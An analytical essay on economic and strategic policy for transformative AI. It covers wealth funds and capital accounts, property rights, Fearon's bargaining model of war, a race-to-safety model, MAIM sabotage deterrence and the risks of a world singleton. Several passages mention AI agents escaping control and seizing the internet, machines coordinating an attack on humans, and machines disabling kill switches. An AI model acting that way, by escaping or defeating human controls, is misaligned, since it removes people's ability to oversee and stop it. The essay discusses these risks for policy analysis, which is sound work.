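A basic income gives people less control than the other government schemes. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) shows why its source of funding matters. In the paper's model, production needs physical capital as well as thinking, and AI eventually does all the essential thinking. Software multiplies faster than chips and robots, so hardware becomes the bottleneck and its owners' share of income approaches 100%. Wages can't distribute this income widely, and capital is already very unequally owned. In the US, the Gini coefficient, where 0 means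 perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares.

Growiec and his co-authors conclude that only policies that target capital or the income from it can permanently reduce inequality. Giving people capital would qualify, as would a basic income if taxes on capital paid for it and it rose with capital income. The model treats both policies as fixed once a government adopts them. But a legislature could cancel the basic income by changing a tax law, while undoing the transfer of capital would mean taking shares from millions of named owners.

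*Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay by two economists at Google DeepMind (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), judges eleven policies by their effects on welfare and on people's agency, their feasibility, and whether they would work in different economic scenarios. Separating agency from welfare is useful because a person can have a comfortable income without any say over whether it continues. A technical paper with the same title, also from Google DeepMind, compares 24 policies and recommends starting with a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income falls below a threshold. This could begin before anyone knows how many jobs AI will destroy. But it is no harder to revoke than a basic income, since the owners keep the capital and a later legislature can lower the threshold.

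Trammell and Ho give the best reply to the worry that promises to share could be revoked. They argue that payments to people who don't work could continue indefinitely, like pensions today. If one rich person evades taxes, the others' taxes fund the courts and inspectors that punish the evader. The others keep paying partly because they would be punished in the same way if they stopped. This system could continue after automation, but it depends on the wealthy expecting one another to maintain it. If most of them expected it to collapse, each would have less reason to pay.

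Governments may also have to choose between a larger sum later and a safer one now. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat a tax on autonomous AGI systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. The best tax rate depends on how heavily people discount the future. In the simplest version, with logarithmic utility, a society that discounts the future by 1% a year should take 1% of the stock each year and let the rest grow. If there is also a 5% chance each year that the public will permanently lose its power to collect, the best rate rises to 6%. A patient government that ignored this risk could let the systems' wealth grow for decades and then find that it could no longer tax them.

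### Funds and shares

A sovereign wealth fund, through which the state owns shares in companies, gives the public more control than a tax. As a shareholder, the state can vote at company meetings and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. A fund would also let Kenya own part of an American AI company that it can't tax, although the American government could freeze the shares.

Alaska shows how a government can keep a fund and still cut what people receive. The state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Its constitution protects the fund's principal but lets politicians set the dividend. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto. Mike Dunleavy won the next election after promising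 full dividends, but the legislature has usually paid less than the old formula required.

American politicians of both parties are now interested in a fund for AI. Prospect reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to redistribute AI wealth, and that President Trump said in June 2026 that he would talk to AI executives about "giving back something to the public". *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to a US fund. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that OpenAI itself offered between 1% and 5%, and had discussed this with the White House for over a year.

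If the leading AI companies were worth $5 trillion together, a fund holding 5% of their shares would be worth $250 billion, or about $735 for each American. Paying out 4% of that a year would give each person $29. If the companies became a hundred times more valuable, the annual payment would be about $2,900. The fund could therefore add a lot to people's incomes if AI produced the growth its makers predict. But 5% of the votes would rarely decide anything, and a government that earned money from AI companies might become more reluctant to restrain them.

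Universal basic capital avoids some of these problems by giving the shares to individuals, who could vote their shares and collect dividends without going through the state. In its economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) supports capital accounts for every American, starting with children, young adults entering work and people in the jobs most exposed to AI. Shares in AI companies could help fund them. Anthropic wants the accounts to start before unemployment rises, since savings need time to grow. Starting early also has a political advantage, because most voters still have jobs and can demand good terms.

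People can lose such accounts by selling them. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply because they needed cash, or entrusted them to funds that collapsed. Within a few years a small group controlled much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this. Anthropic would let people withdraw money for retraining or relocation. This would help them find work but could leave those who lost their jobs first with no capital.

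Governments can also take the accounts back. In 2008 Argentina's government took over private pension accounts worth more than $20 billion. It gave savers rights to a state pension in return, and voters re-elected the president by a wide margin three years later. Argentine workers still had jobs and could have gone on strike, but few thought the accounts were worth defending.

The most extreme option Trammell and Ho consider is giving each citizen some equipment with a kill switch, a device that lets its owner redirect the equipment, shut it down or even destroy it. People could then halt production, much as striking workers do. Trammell and Ho present this partly to illustrate what complete control would mean, and they acknowledge immense risks if a government did it badly. One person who shut down a three-hundred-millionth of the economy would mainly hurt himself, so people would still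 need to organise. They would also need to be sure that the machines could not disable the switches first.

Trammell and Ho ask why the state shouldn't simply give people cash to buy whatever capital they want. They answer that some people would save too little, and that the state may be able to manage a large fund or install switches more cheaply than individuals could. Widespread ownership might also protect people who own nothing, because a small group that owned swarms of self-replicating drones could threaten everyone. All of society would share that benefit, so individuals acting alone would probably buy too little control.

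### What the AI companies have offered

In April 2026, OpenAI published its own plan, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposed a public wealth fund and higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income. Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, points out that the plan gave no source for the fund's money. He also doubts that governments can be trusted with it, since American state and local pension plans already have debts of $1.48 trillion.

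The plan bound OpenAI to very little. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, the company offered up to $100,000 in funding and up to $1 million in product credits to people researching the plan's ideas. Salvaggio also notes that OpenAI proposed audits and incident reports for AI developers less than two years after it lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill with similar measures. He allows that OpenAI may have objected to the bill's details, or to a state making the rules. Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, is more critical and calls the plan an exercise in managing the company's reputation. The later offer of shares would be a more serious commitment, because OpenAI could not easily take them back from the government.

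Anthropic has committed more money. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* announces $350 million of investments, including $200 million for research on economic policies, alongside a policy framework. The framework has three stages, which depend mainly on unemployment. It includes capital accounts in the first stage, at about 5% unemployment, and longer unemployment benefits in the second, at about 10%. New taxes on AI, a sovereign wealth fund and a basic income appear only in the third, when unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share but isn't yet ready to advocate specific policies for that stage.

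Waiting for evidence helps avoid unnecessary taxes, but it is a risky way to make sharing binding, because by the third stage a large part of the public would already have lost the power to strike. Congress could reduce the risk by passing the taxes now, to take effect automatically if unemployment or capital's share of income reached a set level. A later Congress could still repeal them, but the companies would have to win a public fight to get that done.

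### Would property rights protect people who produce nothing?

Giving people assets in advance works only if the law continues to protect those assets. Hanson is optimistic about this. In *Prefer law to values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, he compares choosing future robots to choosing a foreign country to retire in. A sensible retiree looks for low prices, pleasant company and laws that prevent theft, rather than studying surveys of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks people should similarly care less about whether robots share their values than about whether people and robots follow a law that both can accept.

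Hanson's argument depends on the robots using the same law among themselves. They would then have their own reasons to maintain it, just as a country's citizens do whether or not any foreigners retire there. People would have few useful skills, but the economy would be so vast that a small part of it could support them comfortably. In Overcoming Bias' *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson contrasts this with the philosopher David Chalmers's ideal of AI systems that provably keep benign values and pass them on to the systems they build. Hanson thinks it would be easier and safer for each generation to pay the next, through enforceable contracts, to preserve particular loyalties. A reader replied that property is only a social convention.

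*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains how such a convention could protect people who are too weak to defend it. Under the law, everyone agrees in advance to side with the victim when one party tries to rob another. Anyone who wants to rob a weak minority has to persuade a powerful majority to join in, and can expect punishment if the plot fails. Potential recruits also have to worry that the precedent could be used against them later. The powerful don't have to be kind for this to work, but it fails if one party is stronger than all the others together.

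The essay warns that an obvious line between humans and machines would be dangerous. Machines may expect one another to join an attack on humans without having to plot together, and they might feel safe afterwards because no similar line would divide them. The essay therefore recommends a single legal system for everyone, and favors a wide range of robots and human-machine combinations that would blur the boundary.

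The history of Native American land supports this warning. The United States protected property well among its white citizens, but it governed the tribes under separate treaties and laws. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break those treaties without the tribes' consent. Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934. Because the law already treated the tribes' property separately, settlers could take their land without making one another's farms less secure.

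Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. They argue that humans and AIs are otherwise likely to face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. An AI that can earn and own things has something to lose from a war and something to gain from trading with people, but it could also accumulate property.

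People who own today's shares could lose ground to AI-run companies, much as Europe's landed aristocracies lost ground to industrial businesses. When the Industrial Revolution began, British landowners held most of the country's wealth and dominated its Parliament. They seemed well placed to profit from factories and railways, which needed enormous investment. But most of the growth went to new kinds of business that they did not understand or could not easily buy into, and the people who ran those businesses kept much of the earnings. Even shareholders who bought into the AI-run companies might have little control, because the managers would know far more than they did.

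Losing even 1% of their share each year would eventually leave people with little of the economy. If they started out owning everything, they would own half after about 69 years and a tenth after about 230. They would not necessarily become poorer, since in an economy growing by 30% a year, their total wealth would still grow by almost 29% a year. This is compatible with Hanson's comfortable retirement, which requires only a tiny share, but it would leave people with very little influence over the rest of the economy.

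Losing influence can eventually endanger the property too. Cheap American grain reduced British landowners' rents from the late 1870s. In 1911 Parliament stripped the House of Lords, which landowners had long dominated, of its power to block a budget. The top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1919, and many families sold their land. Some kept their fortunes, especially those who owned land in central London. The people who had gained power could take the others' wealth legally by changing the law.

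## Would rivals armed with superintelligence fight or bargain?

Britain's landowners lost their power without a war, partly because they and their opponents obeyed the same Parliament. States have no parliament above them, so a state that is losing relative power may decide to fight while it still can. If one state seemed about to gain superintelligence, its rivals could expect to lose relative power very quickly.

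War is still hard to explain, because both sides lose something by fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why two governments that can foresee those losses don't agree on the likely result in advance and avoid fighting.

### Why a deal usually beats fighting

Suppose countries A and B dispute something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A has a 0.6 chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 0.1. On average, A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better for both than war. If p is A's chance of winning, and c with a subscript is each side's cost, this bargaining range runs from:

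p − c_A to p + c_B

A stronger state can demand more, but its strength alone gives neither side a reason to fight. Fearon assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide whatever they are disputing. The second assumption can hold even for something that can't be physically split, because states can pay each other, take turns or draw lots.

The deal can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If A puts its own chances at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.6, A will want at least 0.7 and B will want at least 0.5, which together is more than there is to share. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Either side could prove its strength by revealing a secret weapon, but that would give the other time to prepare for it.

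Bargaining can also fail if attacking first is a big advantage. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first but only 0.5 if B did, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the stakes by fighting. A then needs at least 0.65 of the stakes to stay at peace, but B will attack if A gets more than 0.6, so no division prevents war. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each shoot the other in the back given the chance.

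### When one side is about to grow stronger

Now suppose A and B divide the same prize in every period, and A's chance of winning a war rises from 0.6 to 0.9 after the first period. From then on, B could expect 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 from a war, so A could leave it with nothing. If B fights in the first period, it secures an average of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 in every period, assuming the war's damage keeps reducing its payoff by 0.1.

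To prevent this war, A can at most concede everything today, which is worth 1 to B. If B weights each next period at δ times the present one, fighting is worth 0.3 + 0.3δ + 0.3δ² and so on, which adds up to 0.3/(1 − δ). This is more than 1 whenever δ is above 0.7. In Fearon's own version, each side suffers the war's losses only once, which lowers the threshold to about 0.68.

B may fight even if it is sure that A will never attack, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once A is stronger. Both countries would be better off if A could bind itself to leave B 0.35 in every period. But A can't make that promise credible, because it would gain by breaking its word once it was strong. This is a commitment problem. Fearon finds some of this fear in Germany in 1914. Russia's army was growing, and a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans without invading Germany.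 He doesn't think this fear was enough to cause the war, but it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

Whether A can keep the peace depends heavily on how fast power shifts. Powell (2006) traced several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. If B values a payoff next year at 0.95 of the same payoff this year, and A's chance of winning rises by 0.01 a year for thirty years, A can keep the peace by giving B about 0.49 in the first year and gradually less after that. If the whole rise comes in a single year, fighting is worth 6 to B and A has only 1 to offer, so B does better by fighting.

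### What advanced AI would change

Better forecasts could remove some disagreements about who would win. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and colleagues, Kreps argues that AGI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings, and that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before it arrives. Fearon, who also contributed a chapter, is more doubtful. Nobody can test a forecast against a war that hasn't happened, and a general can make a route unpredictable by choosing it at random. Imperfect forecasts can still help if they bring A's and B's estimates close enough to leave room for a deal. But each side could also use AI to create decoys and hide its strength.

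AI might help more with checking whether a rival is keeping an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests AI-assisted inspections. An AI inspector could in principle search a data centre's records, report only whether its owner had broken a rule, and then delete everything it had seen, though both sides would have to trust it. Brundage proposes that inspectors account for computing power. Chips can do only so many calculations a second, so a country that can explain how it used nearly all of its chips has little left for a secret project. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, note that civilian and military AI often look identical, so thorough inspections would expose a state's military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable.

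Other effects of AI would make war more likely. According to a paper from OpenAI, nothing has prepared governments for "a century of military science occurring every decade", and this is the kind of rapid shift that leaves A with too little to offer. Leaders might also have less to lose from starting wars if robots fought in place of soldiers. If each side's cost of fighting fell from 0.1 to 0.01, the bargaining range would shrink from 0.5–0.7 to 0.59–0.61, and a small misjudgement of strength would eliminate it.

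A state that is rising too fast can give up some of its new strength to avoid an attack. Fearon sees this in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. The leader in AI could give a rival some of its computing power, or accept the joint off-switch that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. A rival that could shut down the leader's most powerful systems would have less to fear from its rise. But the switch would protect the rival only if the leader couldn't remove it or secretly build another system without one. An AI system designed to enforce a treaty has a similar weakness, because someone may be able to rewrite it.

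### A race to be first

Rivals can also cause a disaster without fighting, by neglecting safety to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the team's safety level, and if it doesn't work, it causes a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

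Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes its AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when:

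s = μ/(e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With five teams, full enmity and μ at 2, the safety level s is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to 20%.

The table uses the model's formulas to show the chance of disaster at full enmity.

| What each team knows | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 8, two teams | μ = 8, five teams |
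|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Teams are always safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows, so it takes little care when another team is close behind. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take big risks, while strong teams can be careful.

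More teams usually make a disaster more likely. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. In that case, five teams are less likely than two to all be weak, so the winner is more likely to be a team strong enough to be careful and still win.

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Unlike the teams in the model, real companies can look at one another's precautions and change their own as they go. Still, the result complicates the case for openness, because knowledge of strength makes this race more dangerous, whereas secrecy about strength can lead to war in Fearon's model. Inspectors might avoid the problem by reporting whether a laboratory follows safety rules without revealing how advanced its systems are. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that teams could merge, or agree to take more care than they would if they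 were competing freely.

### Companies that say they want to slow down

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

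On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. He feared that large groups of AI agents might escape human control and seize the internet, perhaps within six months. Competitors that agree to limit what they produce can break antitrust law, so he asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" covering some conversations about safety, as reported in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all said they agreed the same day.

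Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow their progress, and that subscribers would get less for their money as a result. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. AP's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026) reports that Altman had said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

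The plaintiffs still have to prove the allegations in their lawsuit. Public support for an idea from four executives is weaker than an agreement to carry it out, and none of these reports says that any company has slowed down. The plaintiffs would let each company slow down alone, but in the race model a team that does this is likely to lose to a less careful one. The plaintiffs still have reason to worry about private agreements, since companies that can coordinate on safety can also coordinate to protect their profits. A government that granted a waiver could insist on seeing the companies' agreement.

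### Getting ahead and then sharing

Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies secure its own supply of chips, keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries for as long as possible, and develop powerful AI quickly. The coalition would use this AI to gain military superiority, and it would offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same offer than by competing.

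This strategy would put the coalition in A's position. It might sincerely intend to share, but its adversaries would have to trust it to do so after they had lost the power to make it. Amodei has also written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*). A Chinese leader who believes this has a reason to act before the lead becomes durable.

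The coalition could reassure its adversaries by sharing more at the start, while they could still retaliate if it stopped sharing, but this would also help them catch up. Its supporters can argue that somebody will probably lead in any case, and that governments with voters, courts and a free press are more likely than a dictator to keep a promise. The adversaries may also be unable to stop the coalition, and so have little choice but to wait for its offer. Neither argument provides a way for them to enforce the coalition's promises.

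### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if one great power were about to turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance, the others would threaten to sabotage its project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM a state would disable a dangerous project before its owner could use it. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and might quickly reach superintelligence.

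Under this strategy, B would not have to trust A's promises, because it could prevent A from becoming so much stronger. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is feasible for now because the biggest data centres are hard to put underground, security at most AI companies is poor, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links. They want states to start with milder steps that signal alarm, to discuss which activities they would not tolerate, and to add inspections gradually.

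Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that threatening to destroy a rival's AI project would make the rival stop. They argue that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having it destroyed, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the project down, because the state would have to spend heavily on protecting it.

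A state also has to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments will find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM requires. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that there is no clear threshold for an attack, and prefers mutual restraint. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks recursive self-improvement could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years. They also argue that vague threats can work, since American generals have never said exactly which cyberattacks might bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. The grid example is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons for leaving it alone.

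*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, questions whether the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since they are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn those months into an overwhelming advantage. They also say that false alarms and poor intelligence are dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is partly fair, but a government that has prepared for sabotage and publicly declared it justified may be quicker to carry it out.

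The two camps give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting them so heavily that rivals see a bid for dominance. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The better advice depends on what rivals believe. Better protection makes sabotage less tempting if rivals think they could live with another country's lead. But if they think the winner will dominate them, a project they can't stop gives them a reason to attack early or to strike at something else.

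### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might pull far ahead without attacking anyone. If it started with a quarter of the world's output and grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would produce 90% of the total after about 14 years and 99% within 25.

Other countries would try to copy the leading country's methods. Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first and then put the technology to better use. If two similar economies both grew by 30% a year, a one-year head start would leave the leader only 30% larger than its rival.

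A head start would matter much more if growth kept accelerating. Take two identical economies that double in size in eight years, then in four, then in two and so on, with one starting a year earlier. After 15 years of growth, the leader is twice as large as the follower. Less than eleven months later, it is almost nine times as large. Physical limits would end this acceleration, but the leader might be far ahead by then.

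Even an enormous economy might not allow a country to conquer a nuclear power. Fearon points to North Korea, which has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy but is quite safe from invasion. He compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. He likens a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win.

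To escape this, the leader would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or build an almost perfect defence. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to make either reliable. A first strike would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse, and the rival could respond with decoys, hidden submarines or bombs smuggled into the leader's cities. If he is right, A's chance of winning never gets near 0.9, and B has much less reason to attack early.

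Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole control of superintelligence might overcome nuclear deterrence. Fearon's examples are more concrete, but most require the weaker state to notice the danger in time to respond. Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might still attack.

RAND argues that countries that lose the race to advanced AI could later overtake the leader if they were better at withstanding the accidents and disruption the technology caused.

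Nuclear weapons protect a country's territory and government better than they protect its influence elsewhere. No government could credibly threaten nuclear war every time a richer rival built a factory in space or claimed another asteroid. A country that a rival had outgrown might therefore remain independent and safe from invasion but have almost no say in what happened beyond its borders.

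## Would a single world authority be safer than rivalry?

A state that is about to become much stronger than its rivals can't credibly promise to treat them well, because no higher authority exists to enforce the promise. A world authority could enforce promises between states, but nobody could enforce its own promises, so everyone would have to trust it to keep them.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to stop any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control major matters such as taxes and the division of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist would qualify. Even a moral code could qualify, if its followers favoured one another so effectively that everyone else found it worthwhile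 to join. The United Nations does not qualify, because its most powerful members can ignore it.

### What rivals can't do for themselves

Bostrom thinks a singleton could solve problems that independent powers may never solve, such as arms races. Two rivals that each spend 20% of their output on weapons might be just as safe if both spent 2%, but neither wants to cut first. A singleton could order both to cut and could punish either for cheating. It could also prevent the wasteful race to colonize space in Hanson's model, and stop competition from spreading ways of life that nobody wants.

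Extreme inequality also worries Bostrom. A state or a small group with a decisive technological lead might take most of the world's resources and become a singleton by itself. A world authority set up beforehand might divide the gains more evenly.

Bostrom writes that such authorities, which he calls singletons, "could be good, bad, or neutral". He also doesn't assume a huge bureaucracy, since a superintelligent machine might prevent wars and otherwise go almost unnoticed while people pursued their own goals.

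Governments have solved some global problems without a single world authority. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But substitutes were affordable and a country gained little by cheating, whereas a country that secretly broke a ban on superintelligence might gain power over everyone else. Voluntary treaties are therefore weakest when cheating could bring that much power, which is also when a single authority would help most.

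Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. One of his reasons is that human organisation has grown from bands to city-states to nations and international bodies. Recent history fits this trend less well. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, largely because empires broke up. His argument from technology is stronger. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection would help an authority find its opponents, and a group with a large enough lead in AI could stop others from catching up.

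### All the eggs in one basket

Bostrom also gives the main objection, that if a singleton goes bad, its whole civilisation does too. In a world of many states, a state with a ruinous economic system may lose ground to its competitors or be invaded. Its people can emigrate, or see from other countries that life could be better.

Whether a single world authority would be safer than rivalry depends partly on how far one bad government's harm can spread. Suppose every government, national or global, has a 10% chance of turning tyrannical. Under a world government, everyone has a 10% chance of living under a tyranny with nobody outside to help. With ten states whose fates are independent, the chance that all ten turn tyrannical is one in ten billion, so there would almost certainly be somewhere to flee. But the chance that at least one does is about 65%. If one tyranny could destroy the other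 nine countries, ten states would be much more dangerous than one.

In a chapter excerpted on Econlib in 2005, the economist Bryan Caplan studied how tyrannies end. Hitler's rule ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and China allowed its people more normal lives after Mao's. Caplan asks whether totalitarian states are bound to be short-lived or the world has been lucky.

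He thinks their survival depends mainly on succession, because each new ruler has to believe in the system. Rival countries make this difficult, because a regime that keeps its future leaders ignorant of them falls behind, but leaders who learn about them may lose faith in the system. Alexander Yakovlev, for example, studied at Columbia University and spent ten years as Soviet ambassador to Canada before he helped Mikhail Gorbachev open up the Soviet system.

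How long a regime lasts depends heavily on the chance of reform at each succession. If a regime changes its ruler every 20 years and has a one-in-three chance of reform each time, its chance of surviving 50 successions, or a thousand years, is about one in 600 million. If the chance of reform falls to 1%, its chance of surviving that long rises to 60%. Under a world government, people would have no other country to compare their own with, and technology might end succession altogether by keeping a ruler alive or enforcing a dead ruler's wishes.

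North Korea is a partial counterexample. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice, next door to a much richer and freer South Korea. It has kept power by cutting most of its people off from the world, which has left them poor. A world government could isolate people from alternatives without falling behind a rival state.

On Econlib in 2008, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He warned that people who want a world government to prevent other catastrophes could bring this one about. Ilya Somin, a law professor, guessed on the blog Volokh Conspiracy that if a world government did form, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be "far less than 50%", but still high enough to worry about. Neither figure comes from data, and the two aren't directly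 comparable, because Somin assumed that a world government exists, while Caplan included the chance that one never does.

In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government*, Somin points out that people harmed by the policies of a world government, even a democratic one, could not "vote with their feet" by leaving, as they can now. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* takes Caplan's warning seriously but replies that some global unity may be worth the risk because it could help prevent other disasters.

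Hanson's fears about world government have changed. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that he had long worried that such a government might rot, lead civilisation to suicide or forbid people to colonise the universe. Bostrom's definition of a singleton suggests why it might forbid colonisation. A world government stops being a singleton if independent colonies exist within reach, so a ruler who wanted to stay supreme would have to control the colonists or keep them at home.

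Hanson thought existing forms of government were too clumsy to run a world for long, but he now worries more about a competent government with bad goals. His own invention, futarchy, could make such a government possible. Under futarchy, people vote on how to measure success, and betting markets predict which policies would achieve it. A world futarchy whose goals were to preserve itself and please its residents might be very good at preventing rivals, while its contented population shrank towards extinction.

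In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that weak government may be a major reason why past societies competed so much and adapted so well. Stronger government would help societies with good goals and speed the decline of those with bad ones. Hanson thinks these differing outcomes would be useful in the long run, but that benefit depends on having several societies. If a single world government failed, no other society could take its place.

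### Europe's quarrelling states

Some historians use similar reasoning to explain why modern industry began in Europe. In *The European Miracle* (1981), Eric Jones argued that rivalry among European states limited what any one ruler could forbid or seize. A common example is Columbus, who was turned down by the king of Portugal and at first by the Spanish court, before Ferdinand and Isabella agreed to back his voyage in 1492. China had sent much larger fleets as far as East Africa between 1405 and 1433, but when the Ming court ended those voyages, there was no rival Chinese court to continue them.

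Skilled people could also take their knowledge to a competitor. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685, thousands of Protestants moved to Prussia. In a 2014 study, Erik Hornung found that over a century later, textile workshops were still more productive in the Prussian towns where more of these refugees had settled.

Other historians doubt that rivalry explains so much. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as the richest parts of Europe until the late eighteenth century. He attributed much of Britain's later lead to conveniently located coal and to land in the Americas. S. R. Epstein argued in *Freedom and Growth* (2000) that Europe had too many competing authorities, because towns and lords held back trade with their own tolls and privileges until stronger states overruled them. India also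 had rival states in the eighteenth century, but no industrial revolution.

Joel Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that European thinkers could escape a censor without losing their audience, because Europe's rulers were divided but its scholars wrote to one another across borders and read the same books. This suggests that the freedom to leave and to share ideas mattered more than rivalry alone. A good singleton could try to preserve that freedom, and Bostrom suggests that it might deliberately maintain different societies, but it could also later take that freedom away.

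Europe's competition was also bloody. The Thirty Years' War reduced the population of the German lands by perhaps a fifth or more. Europe could recover and go on competing because nobody had weapons that could kill everyone.

### Who would write the instructions?

People would still disagree under a single world authority, and factions would compete to control it, as Soviet ministers fought over a single economic plan. If a superintelligence carried out the authority's decisions, the most valuable thing to control would be the instructions given to it.

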